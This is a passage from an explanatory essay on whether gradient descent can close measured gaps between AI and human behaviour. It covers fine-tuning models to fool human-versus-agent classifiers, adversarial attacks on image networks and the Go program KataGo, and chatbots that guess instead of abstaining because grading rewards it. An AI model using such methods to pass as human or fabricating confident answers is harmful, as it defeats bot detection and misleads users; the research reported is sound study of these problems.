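People recruited online and three AI agents (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) were given 30 short tasks. The results of 97 people were kept. Each agent did all the tasks 50 times, using the same web pages as the people. It received a screenshot and replied with an action, such as clicking on a particular spot. No task took more than ten rounds or a minute of a person's time.

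For each task, Rmus and colleagues recorded one main score and several features of the behaviour that produced it. In a gambling task, for example, they measured how often players repeated a choice after winning and how often they switched after losing. In memory tasks, they checked whether players remembered the first and last items better than those in the middle, as people usually do.

On 13 of the 30 tasks, the agents' scores didn't differ significantly from people's. This doesn't prove that there was no difference, but the measured differences were small. Rmus and colleagues used Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. The median d was 0.08 on those 13 tasks and 1.29 on the other 17. Some of the other 17 required players to follow moving images, which is hard for an agent that receives only screenshots.

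They then trained a classifier on each task to separate people from agents. They measured its performance by AUC (area under the curve), which is the share of all possible pairs of one person and one agent in which the classifier rates the person as more likely to be human. If two people get ratings of 0.9 and 0.6 and two agents get 0.7 and 0.2, the classifier orders three of the four pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

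| Information given to the classifier | AUC on 13 matched tasks | AUC on 17 other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Main score only | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Features of behaviour | 0.88 | 0.87 |

On the matched tasks, scores barely distinguished people from machines, but the other features separated them well. For example, people and agents were equally good at solving CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, but they clicked on the pictures in different orders.

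The study probably makes the agents look less human than they could be. The published prompts asked them to do the tasks, not to imitate people. Some instructions also differed. In a task where players turn over numbered tiles before choosing between two rows, people were told that each tile cost points. The agents' prompt didn't mention the cost, although it may have been visible on the screen. A person who didn't know about the cost might also have turned over more tiles.

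### Adding the difference to the loss

If the optimistic argument is right, engineers can train away any difference that a classifier can detect. Rmus and colleagues tried to do this on three tasks: the tile task, the card-sorting test and a gambling task in which players draw from four decks with different risks. They chose tasks that were easy to convert to text so they could compare the results with Centaur.

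They fine-tuned five models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, in two ways. The first was ordinary imitation, in which training lowered the cross-entropy of each human choice. Rmus and colleagues point out that small errors in individual choices can accumulate over a run, leaving its overall pattern unlike a person's. Their second method therefore added a penalty for differences in the pattern itself:

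loss = cross-entropy + λ Σ w_k [(f_k − μ_k)/σ_k]²

Here f_k is the model's value for feature k, such as how often it repeats its last choice. The human average is μ_k and the spread among people is σ_k. The weight w_k makes some features count more than others, and λ sets the importance of the whole penalty relative to the cross-entropy.

A count of repetitions has no useful gradient, so Rmus and colleagues used the model's probabilities instead. Suppose the model chose deck C last time and now gives the four decks probabilities of 15%, 10%, 30% and 45%. Its repetition rate for this round is 0.30, whichever deck it chooses next. Decks C and D are the safer ones, so its rate of safe choices is 0.30 + 0.45 = 0.75. If people averaged 0.60 with a spread of 0.20, the penalty for this feature would be ((0.75 − 0.60)/0.20)² = 0.56. To continue the run, the program draws one deck according to the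 probabilities and adds the outcome to the model's history.

This second method also deals with part of the compounding problem, because the model trains on histories that it produced itself.

The researchers measured success by averaging the size of Cohen's d over all the features, so a smaller figure means more human-like behaviour:

| Model | Average distance from people |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.65 |
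| GPT-5 | 1.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.07 |
| Smallest model before fine-tuning | 0.86 |
| Centaur | 0.44 |
| Imitation of choices, average of five models | 0.40 |
| Imitation plus penalty, average of five models | 0.22 |

By a rough calculation, even a perfect imitator would differ from people by about 0.1 by chance in a comparison of 200 runs with 97 people. The penalty therefore removed most of the measured gap that ordinary imitation had left.

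It did so with very little data. Each model learned from about half of the participants, who together made only about 500 choices in the gambling task. Larger models did no better. With the penalty, the smallest model came closest to people, at 0.06, and the largest was furthest away, at 0.40.

Centaur's results also support Namazova and colleagues' earlier finding that it makes too many errors on the card-sorting test. Its distance from people was 0.76 on that test but only 0.15 on the tile task. Claude, which nobody had fine-tuned to imitate people in these tasks, was closer to them on the card-sorting test, at 0.48.

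The three commercial agents behaved less like people overall than a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. Post-training, which turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant, may be partly responsible. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation, but the small model had also been post-trained.

Rmus and colleagues also trained a new classifier to distinguish people from the commercial agents and the five models before fine-tuning. It classed as human 44% of Centaur's runs, 42% of runs from models trained by imitation and 66% from models trained with the penalty. For the largest model trained with the penalty, it classed 90.5% of runs as human. But the classifier was not trained on runs from any of the fine-tuned models. A judge who could study those runs might find new ways to recognise them, just as the discriminator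 in adversarial training keeps learning as the generator improves.

### Goodhart's law in the results

The penalty covered only the features that Rmus and colleagues had chosen, so they held some features back from training and measured them afterwards. They also trained models on one task and tested them on another. Averaged over the five model sizes, the results were:

| Test | Distance, imitation only | Distance, with penalty | Classed as human, imitation only | Classed as human, with penalty |
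|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features in the penalty | 0.40 | 0.22 | 42% | 66% |
| Other features, same task | 0.38 | 0.36 | 34% | 39% |
| A different task | 0.62 | 0.66 | 17% | 20% |

The models trained with the penalty had a large advantage on the chosen features but almost none on the others. On a different task, they matched human behaviour slightly less closely than the models trained by imitation alone.

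This is an example of Goodhart's law. Before training, the chosen features were a reasonable measure of how human a run was, but once training had optimised them, they made runs look more human than they were. The effect was clearest in the model with 7 billion parameters, where adding the penalty reduced the distance to human behaviour from 0.27 to 0.17 on the chosen features but increased it from 0.23 to 0.52 on the other features.

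A model can satisfy such a penalty without behaving like people. Suppose people repeat their last choice 40% of the time, mostly after a win. A model that repeats 40% of its choices regardless of the outcome has the same average. A researcher could add repetition after wins to the penalty, but the model could still be wrong about repetition after two wins in a row. The penalty also compares the model only with the human average, so a model that always played like the average person would satisfy it fully without showing the variety found among people.

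Cross-entropy on whole runs doesn't have this weakness in principle, because a perfect match covers every feature, including those nobody has thought of. But 500 choices are far too few to estimate the probability of every possible run. The penalty helped by specifying which patterns mattered, but its effect was largely limited to those patterns.

Some such efforts still help despite the law. The smallest model kept much of its advantage on the features held back from training, where its distance was 0.32, compared with 0.66 for imitation alone. Some human-likeness also carried over between tasks. The classifier judged an average of about 11% of the five models' runs to be human before any fine-tuning, and 17% to 20% after fine-tuning on a different task.

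The evidence comes from a small study. The fine-tuning experiments covered three tasks, and all the participants came from one online pool, so "human" here means people like them. Rmus and colleagues suggest training a model on many tasks at once, which might transfer better than training on a single task. Three of the four researchers work for Proof of Human, a company with a commercial interest in telling people from machines. The researchers also propose generating new tests automatically so that judges can stay ahead of models trained on the old ones. If that worked, engineers could close each gap after someone had measured it, but judges would already be testing for a different one.

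### Human data that carried over

Some training on human judgements has had wider benefits. Image networks are good at telling similar breeds of dog apart but often miss broader relationships, such as that all animals are more like each other than like vehicles. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) trained a "teacher" network to imitate people's judgements of which images are similar, then used it to fine-tune other networks.

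The fine-tuned networks came closer to human judgements on a range of similarity tests, including one with new data. They also did better on several ordinary image tasks and on images unlike those in their training data. This is probably because similarity judgements reflect how people organise their knowledge in general. How often a player switches decks after a loss is a much narrower fact about people, and learning it does little to help a model sort cards.

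Whether a model can stand in for human participants depends on the use. Huang and colleagues found that Centaur ranked low at predicting individuals, but this may not matter to a psychologist who is testing an experiment before paying volunteers and needs only the broad pattern of results.

*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (September 2026) tests this use of Centaur. AI agents based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro developed theories of how people choose between two options, using experiments in which Centaur played the participants. Each experiment had 25 simulated participants, each making about 96 choices. The researchers then checked the theories against ten experiments with real people, which the agents hadn't used, and found that theories built on simulated data can generalise to humans. This is a less demanding test than fooling a classifier, because a theory can correctly predict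 which option most people prefer even if a classifier could tell the simulated participants' individual runs from human ones.

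## Failures that have persisted despite years of investment

Sceptics can also point to gaps that researchers measured a decade ago and have had time and money to work on since. Some of these remain, and sceptics can argue that they should be gone if gradient descent could remove any gap that people can measure.

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, argues in *Deep Learning with Python* that deep learning models can't cope with new kinds of problem, that small changes in wording throw them off, and that they learn step-by-step procedures such as addition only approximately. By his account, nobody has made any progress on these problems since he started pointing them out in 2017, although models have become 10,000 to 100,000 times larger. He blames the fact that developers still fit curves to data by gradient descent.

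A gap's persistence suggests that gradient descent can't close it only if three conditions hold. People must have tried to close the gap, not just studied or tolerated it. They must also have had a measure that training could use, and enough time and computing power. If any of these conditions is missing, the gap may remain only because nobody has closed it yet.

The longer and harder researchers have tried to close a gap, the more its persistence suggests that it is unclosable. As a rough calculation, suppose you start with a 50% probability that a gap is unclosable, and think that if it can be closed, researchers have a 10% chance of closing it in any given year. A closable gap then has a 0.9¹² = 28% chance of surviving for twelve years, while an unclosable one is certain to survive. If the gap is still there after twelve years, your probability that it is unclosable should rise to 1/(1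 + 0.28) = 78%. It should rise to 99% if the yearly chance is 30%, but only to 59% if the yearly chance is 3%. When researchers neglect a gap, the yearly chance is very low, so its survival for ten years is almost no evidence that it is unclosable.

### Pictures that fool networks

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes to a picture too small for people to notice could make an image network give the wrong answer. Researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples. In Chollet's example, a network mistakes a panda for a gibbon.

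Attackers use the same mathematics as the engineers who train the network, but they change the picture instead of the parameters, and they raise the loss instead of lowering it. Tiny changes are enough because a picture contains so many numbers. For example, a very simple network might multiply each input by a weight of 0.05 or −0.05 and add up the results to get a logit. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. If an attacker changes each one by 8/255 (about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1) in the harmful direction, the logit falls by 3,072 × 0.05 × 0.031, or about 4.8, which cuts a probability of 90% to 7%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the logit by less than 0.1.

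The main defence is adversarial training. For each training picture, a program searches for the most damaging change that the rules permit, and gradient descent then lowers the loss on the altered picture. In other words, training tries to minimise

average over pictures of [the largest loss that any permitted change can cause].

Engineers can therefore measure this gap and train on that measure directly. They have done so for about a decade, and attackers have kept finding ways around the resulting defences. *Position* (2025), a paper on defences with mathematical guarantees, describes the history as a game of cat and mouse in which each defence counters a specific attack and usually fails against others. Adversarial training stopped the early attacks, which took a single step along the gradient, and researchers then developed attacks that take many steps.

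Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked why small, deliberate changes to pictures still fooled networks even on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Networks classify the unaltered pictures almost perfectly, but when an attacker could change every colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, the best network before their study got 71% right.

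Researchers trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of artificial data and fitted a formula like the one Hoffmann and colleagues used for language models, adding a term for picture quality. They then used the formula to choose the model size and amount of data. Their best network correctly classified 73.7% of pictures altered to fool it and 93.7% of unaltered ones, so the defence also reduced ordinary accuracy somewhat.

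According to the formula, accuracy under attack will level off near 90% even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best AI chips of the time. Their record-breaking network had used more than 10²¹, so the estimate extrapolates to as much as a billion times more computation. That makes it fragile, and it applies only to similar training methods. A better method would change the curve, and their own settings already matched the previous record with 20% less computation.

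Bartoldson and colleagues then tested three members of their team on the 2,629 altered pictures, out of 10,000, that had fooled the best network. On average, they identified about 64% of these pictures correctly. If we assume they would have got all the others right, their accuracy on the full set is about 90%, close to the level where the formula flattens out.

People failed partly because some pictures no longer showed the labelled object. Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 pictures as invalid because hardly any of their raters (the three people and GPT-4) could recognise that object. In 39% of these, the attack had produced a picture of something else, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's score to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%. The network is about 17 points behind people with or without them,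 but on the full set it is 26 points short of a perfect score. More than a third of that 26-point shortfall is therefore not a gap between the network and people.

The comparison also favours people because the attacker designed the pictures to fool the network, not the raters. Bartoldson and colleagues warn that their figures don't show how people would do under direct attack. Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's perception, so the human worst case is unknown. The sample was also very small, with three raters from the team that ran the study.

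Researchers have had years to work on adversarial examples and a measure they can train networks on, but it is less clear that they have tried hard to solve the problem. Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), calls adversarial examples almost the only deep learning problem from 2013–14 that remains. He adds that the developers of leading networks rarely try to reduce them and usually work around them instead. Research continues, and *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) presents a method that outperforms its rivals when attacks run for hundreds of steps. But a company that sells image recognition to ordinary customers gains little from adversarial training if the training makes the product less accurate on ordinary pictures.

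### A Go program that amateurs can understand how to beat

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes attackers trained to beat KataGo, a leading open-source program for the board game Go. They won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman settings. The attackers don't play Go well, but they steer the game towards a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo fails to defend. Human experts have learned to beat the program the same way. This happened even though Go should be an easier case, since programs have played far better than people for years, an opponent can only make legal moves, and a program that defends itself better doesn't have to play worse the rest of the time.

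KataGo's developers started training it on such positions in December 2022, and it learned to beat the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defence and two of their own against new attackers:

| Defence | New attack | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computation, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on positions from the old attack | A variant of the ring attack | 92% | 8% |
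| Practice on positions from the old attack | A new trick that makes KataGo give away two stones | 91% | 6% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A variant of the ring attack | 90% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Another variant | 81% | Under 5% |

For their third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's network with a transformer, in case the older design was to blame. Ring attacks beat the transformer too. They now suspect the cause is self-play, in which the program learns by playing against copies of itself. Training only against its own style of play gives a program little incentive to explore strange positions.

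Having KataGo examine more positions per move helps, but not reliably. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research group FAR.AI, reports that one attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo examined 16 times as many positions. But another attacker still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at the higher setting, where KataGo examines about a thousand times as many positions as it needs to be superhuman.

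In these experiments, the optimists' first four premises held within each round of training, but the fifth failed. The defender learned to beat the latest attacker in more than 95% of games at a moderate search depth. To a person, the variants of the ring attack look nearly the same and are equally easy to defend against, but a program that had learned to defend against eight of them still lost to the ninth. The attackers were also trained by gradient descent, so the same method found new weaknesses with a fraction of the resources needed to repair the old ones.

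The results are much less convincing as evidence that the weakness can't be fixed. Only 0.08% of KataGo's training games started from the dangerous positions at first, and later a few tenths of a percent did. Tseng and colleagues used 18% in their own defence, but theirs was a single research project rather than an industry-wide effort. They think a robust Go program may be possible with significant changes to the design.

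### Confident falsehoods

Chatbots still make things up, a fault usually called hallucination, even though developers have strong commercial reasons to stop it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Most people asked for a stranger's birthday would say "I don't know", so this error is also a gap between machine and human behaviour.

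Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, trace the fault to two stages of training. The first is pre-training on text. They prove that this tends to produce falsehoods even if every statement in the text is true, by connecting the ability to write true statements with the ability to recognise them. Let E be the set of plausible false statements and V the set of valid ones, with |E| and |V| their sizes. We can turn any language model into a judge by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Then test the judge on a mixture that is half valid and half false. The theorem is

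model's error rate ≥ 2 × judge's error rate − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ measures a kind of miscalibration, and is small when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training data, so the model gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 false dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date's probability is just below that, so the judge rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, but that date makes up half the test, so its error rate is 1/2. Here δ is zero, and the theorem puts the model's error rate at 1 − 1/364 or more, about 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

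No training method can find a date that isn't in the data. For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues expect a pre-trained model to be wrong at least as often as the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear once matters because it indicates how many others are missing from the data. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the text repeats it so often.

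But a model could say that it doesn't know the date, and developers could teach it to do so in post-training, the second stage of training. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers instead use this stage to teach models to guess. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure.

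The policy gradients described earlier show how this affects a model. Suppose its best guess has a 20% chance of being right, and it currently guesses half the time and says "I don't know" the other half. If a wrong answer loses no points, a guess is worth 0.2 points on average. The slope of the expected score with respect to the logit for guessing is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05, so training makes the model guess more. If a wrong answer loses one point, a guess is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average. The slope is then −0.15, and the same algorithm trains the model to say "I don't know" more often.

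If a wrong answer loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gave some. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) found no such credit in four other widely used tests, one of which, a set of school mathematics problems, is also used as training material. A model trained on it gets no credit for declining to answer, so it learns to always produce a number, even in situations where declining would be right.

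### Whether falsehoods are inevitable

Other researchers think hallucination has more fundamental causes than grading. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that current tests make hallucination worse but argues that theoretical limits and flawed data guarantee some of it anyway. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs, and concludes that, if the proof is right, developers can only manage the problem and be open about it.

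*Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the research, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can decline to answer. The two sides mostly use different definitions. Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the correct answer as a hallucination, so a model that says "I don't know" to a question with an answer counts as hallucinating. Kalai and colleagues count only plausible falsehoods. By their definition, a model that always says "I don't know" never hallucinates, though it would be useless. OpenAI accepts that no model will answer everything correctly, since some questions have no available answer.

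A model may invent an answer because it can't retrieve the fact or because training has rewarded it for not abstaining. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) criticises Kalai and colleagues for naming both causes without separating them in an experiment. It proposes separating them by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer, since the model is about equally unable to answer both but the honest response differs.

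*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested part of its argument by giving 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers also tried a simple remedy: the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the penalty for a wrong answer and the scoring applied it, the remedy improved all four models' results at every penalty, including zero.

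The same experiment shows that telling models the penalty for a wrong answer isn't enough. Without the remedy, all four models scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better to answer nothing. At a penalty of 3, a score below zero means that more than a quarter of a model's answers were wrong, even though it had been told to answer only if it was more than 75% sure. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough to avoid negative scores.

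High accuracy in recent systems does not guarantee honesty about what they don't know. According to Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 set a record in April 2026 by correctly answering 57% of the questions on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its hallucination rate, the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly instead of declining, was nearly nine in ten. Out of 100 questions, it therefore got about 38 wrong and admitted ignorance on about five. The article calls this outcome structurally inevitable, but Kalai and colleagues conclude that it is avoidable, an unintended result of how developers train and grade their models.

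OpenAI's o4-mini answered more than three quarters of a set of 4,326 questions incorrectly. On the same questions, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it abstained more, and its accuracy was only slightly lower. *I-CALM* (2026) mentions several methods that teach models to abstain by changing the reward during training. If gradient descent were the obstacle, changing the reward shouldn't help this much.

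Developers have therefore not yet properly run the test that the argument from persistence needs. They have spent heavily on making chatbots more reliable, while choosing between models largely by scores that favour guessing. Better grading won't remove all of the difficulty, because a model must still estimate how likely it is to be right before it can decide whether to answer. The negative scores above suggest that leading models are too confident even when they are given the rules.

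### Driverless cars

For most of the last decade, driverless cars were the sceptics' best example. In 2016 Ford promised a driverless taxi service by 2021, and in April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Neither happened. By 2022 companies had invested an estimated $100 billion in the technology. Ford and Volkswagen shut down their joint venture, Argo AI, that year, and General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in 2024 after spending more than $10 billion.

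Waymo, which started as a Google project in 2009, began carrying members of the public in Phoenix without a driver in October 2020. By the autumn of 2025 it had more than 2,000 cars in several American cities. Yet anyone who applied the argument from persistence in 2022 would have had good reason to think that real effort on driverless cars had failed.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. The researchers work for Waymo, though they published their methods. The distance is also too short to say much about deaths. About 1.3 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so we would expect fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles even with human drivers.

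That figure also helps explain why progress took so long. A driver's worst mistakes are so rare that a car can go tens of millions of miles without giving engineers an example to learn from. They have to use near misses, staged tests and simulations as substitutes for real examples.

Gradient descent is only partly responsible for Waymo's success. Engineers use it to train the networks that recognise pedestrians and predict what other drivers will do, and no one has found a workable substitute for that. But Waymo's cars also carry lidar, which measures distances directly with laser pulses, so a network doesn't have to infer them from pictures. The cars have detailed maps of the streets they serve, and staff can send them guidance remotely when the software can't resolve a situation. The company also chooses where the cars operate and tests new areas before adding them, which reduces distribution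 shift independently of training.

Tesla has relied much more on learning, with cameras as the main sensors and no detailed maps of that kind. Through 2025 its customers still had to supervise their cars. This is only weak evidence that learning alone wasn't enough, because the two companies also differ in where their cars drive and how much their equipment costs.

Self-driving cars were still a failure after thirteen years and $100 billion of investment, but they succeeded within a few more years, at least in some cities. They closed the safety gap with human drivers without driving like people, which was never the aim. The improvement came from the whole system, so it only partly supports the optimistic argument.

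### Checking an old list

These cases were easy to find because they are well known for persisting. A fairer test is to count how many failures remain from a list published before anyone knew which would persist.

In 2022 the psychologist Steven Pinker debated AI with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on Aaronson's blog. In a letter reproduced on his own website, Pinker discusses the blogger Scott Alexander's forecast that each larger GPT would avoid the blunders that Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis had found in the one before. Pinker replied "Perhaps, though I doubt it", because he thought that even astronomical amounts of training text could at best compensate for the lack of a model of the world. He also wrote that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write articles or legal briefs, except to show how well it could fake them.

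Alexander's forecast has held up better. In one of Marcus and Davis's 2020 tests, a character adds a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the character drink it and die. Later chatbots don't make this mistake, and people now use them routinely for email, articles and legal drafts.

Pinker's other claims have held up better. He noted that GPT-3 had needed half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children speak quite well after three years. Developers have since used even more text. He also insisted that Marcus and Davis's challenges were experiments on whether human language works the way GPT-3 does, not bets. A larger model that passes them might still work differently from the way people do. Pinker was writing about the process behind the behaviour, which the optimists' conclusion doesn't cover.

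Chollet's list of failures has held up less well than he expected. It included a simple visual puzzle that he said no leading model could solve because it resembled nothing in the training data. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* that a model had scored 97.5% on his first collection of such puzzles. Chollet also wrote that language models add numbers correctly only about 70% of the time unless they run a program to do it.

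A model that adds two numbers of up to four digits in one go has to get 100 million possible pairs right, each in a fixed number of operations. If it writes out the sum column by column, each step adds two digits and a carry, so it has only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases to learn. Kalai and colleagues documented another case where writing out the steps helped. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 said that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three D's. The model receives the word as four chunks (D, EEP, SEE and K) rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason in writing before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

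Chollet could reply that he criticised a different kind of system. He described a model as a fixed chain of smooth transformations, whereas a model that writes out its work can carry out as many steps as it needs. That distinction is fair, but gradient descent also trained the models that write out their work. This counts against his claim that the faults are inherent in fitting curves by gradient descent, and supports a narrower claim about networks that have to answer at once.

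Chollet's complaint about wording is harder to settle. For some months after its release, ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers, because its training data contained many copies of the trick question in which both weigh one kilo. Developers fixed that error. Chollet calls fixing failures this way whack-a-mole, and writes that over 25,000 people work full time reviewing failures and supplying better answers. If so, a model's success on a published riddle may only mean that the riddle and its answer are now in the training data. Fresh variants are needed to test whether a fix is general. Tseng and colleagues kept producing such variants in Go, and found that the fixes usually didn't carry over to them.

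The failures that remain on such lists are also a biased sample. Suppose researchers noticed 20 closable gaps in 2013, and each open gap had a 10% chance of being closed in any year. After twelve years, about six would still be open (20 × 0.28). A sceptic could point to those six as proof of a deep limit, even though there was none. Gwern's remark that hardly any other problems from 2013–14 remain suggests that the case of adversarial examples may partly reflect this selection bias.

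Another reason to doubt that the remaining failures are impossible to fix is that each one shrinks when engineers train on it. Adversarial training raises a network's accuracy under attack to over 70%, a defended Go program beats every attacker it has trained against, and chatbots abstain when they are rewarded for it. By contrast, when Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks on 30-bit parities, the networks did no better than guessing. Engineers haven't found a practical way to make the image and Go defences work against attacks they didn't train on, and they have only recently begun to reward chatbots for the behaviour they want.

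## Learning from few examples and learning on the job

Training KataGo against known ring attacks didn't prepare it for new variants. People seem to learn more from each example than machines do, and they keep learning after they start a job. The losses described so far mostly don't measure these differences.

### Making learning part of the loss

A trained model's cross-entropy depends on its final parameters, not on how it reached them. Suppose two models choose option A 70% of the time, as people do, but one needed ten examples to learn this and the other needed ten million. Both have zero divergence from human choices, so gradient descent would change neither. How fast a model learns depends on the network's design, its starting parameters and the training procedure, and ordinary training adjusts none of these.

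Meta-learning gets round this by training a model on many tasks and putting the learning inside its input. For each task, the model receives a few examples D and a new question x, and has to predict the answer y. Training lowers

average over tasks of −ln Q(y | x, D).

The parameters are the same for every task, so the model can do well only by using D. The parameters stay fixed after training, but the model can still learn a new task from examples in its input, which is called in-context learning.

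Suppose each task is a coin with its own bias, and all biases are equally common. A model that has seen k heads in n flips minimises its cross-entropy by giving the next head a probability of

(k + 1)/(n + 2).

Before any flips this is 50%, and after three heads in a row it is 80%. A network trained on enough coins will approach this formula, so it can learn about a new coin from three flips without any change to its parameters.

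The learner that performs best may not be the one that behaves most like a person. After a coin lands heads three times, some people expect tails because they think it is due. If engineers trained the network on people's recorded guesses instead of the actual flips, it would learn to make this mistake too. Engineers can therefore use meta-learning to close either the gap in learning performance or the gap in behaviour.

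Centaur was in effect trained to reproduce human learning, since its training transcripts showed participants learning as they played. It adapted weakly when it played alone, which suggests that including human learning in the loss isn't enough to reproduce it.

Language models acquire some in-context learning from ordinary text, probably because so many documents set up a pattern and then continue it. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern describes the mechanism as a restricted form of gradient descent that the network performs on its input. He also cites an experiment on learning to translate an unfamiliar language from a single grammar book. But in-context learning works best on tasks like those in the training data, and the model loses what it learned this way when its context is cleared.

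### Fifty million words

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites studies in which children process sentences much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. Oh and Linzen give a figure of up to 15 trillion words for Llama 3's training, or 300,000 times as many. In *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI*, the blogger Goedecke assumes 25 trillion training tokens for a model the size of Kimi K3, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters. That is roughly 19 trillion words, nearly 400,000 times what a child hears by the age of five.

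These ratios exaggerate the difference in efficiency, because the models also learn medicine, law, programming and dozens of languages. Gwern doubts that anyone could score close to a language model on the full range of questions developers use to test such models.

Some people argue that children get just as much data as models, counting everything they see, hear and touch. Gwern replies that most of this input is repetitive, and that a picture's content amounts to a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. A child usually sees the same room from one second to the next. But even if they saw a completely new picture every second, 16 hours a day for five years, and each was worth 300 tokens, the total would be about 32 billion tokens, some 800 times less than 25 trillion.

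Gwern also points out that deaf and blind people often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. He says they do much worse on language tasks, so this is weaker evidence about language. He adds that training models on pictures as well as text hasn't greatly changed how fast their loss falls with scale.

Children can also choose what to learn about by exploring and asking questions. In theory, a learner who picks the most informative examples needs far fewer of them. Gwern doubts that this explains the gap either, because children often choose to watch the same video hundreds of times.

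### Models on a child's diet

Limiting the model to about as many words as a child hears makes the comparison fairer. Researchers have done this since 2023 in the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train the best language model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that competitors may go through the data up to ten times and use as much computation as they like.

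One of the main tests, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Bazin and colleagues compared the results:

| Model or group | BLiMP score |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| GPT-2 design, 100 million words | 75% |
| GPT-BERT, 10 million words | 81% |
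| GPT-BERT, 100 million words | 86% |
| Individual adults | About 90% |
| Adults' combined answers | 96% |

GPT-BERT, which won the 2024 round, learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words. It had the highest BLiMP scores in the comparison, which included winners from 2025. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, 2025) nevertheless reports that some 2025 entries outperformed the best methods of earlier years. The 2026 round adds a track for models of English, Dutch and Chinese (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

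Models do much worse on constructions that children rarely hear but still master. To turn "The man who is tall is sleeping" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is" to the front. A learner who moved the first one would say "Is the man who tall is sleeping?" Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on about 10 million words of conversation with children don't follow the correct rule. On a test of such constructions, a GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65% (guessing would score 50%). On the items about forming questions, it did little better than guessing, and training on 50 million words didn't help.

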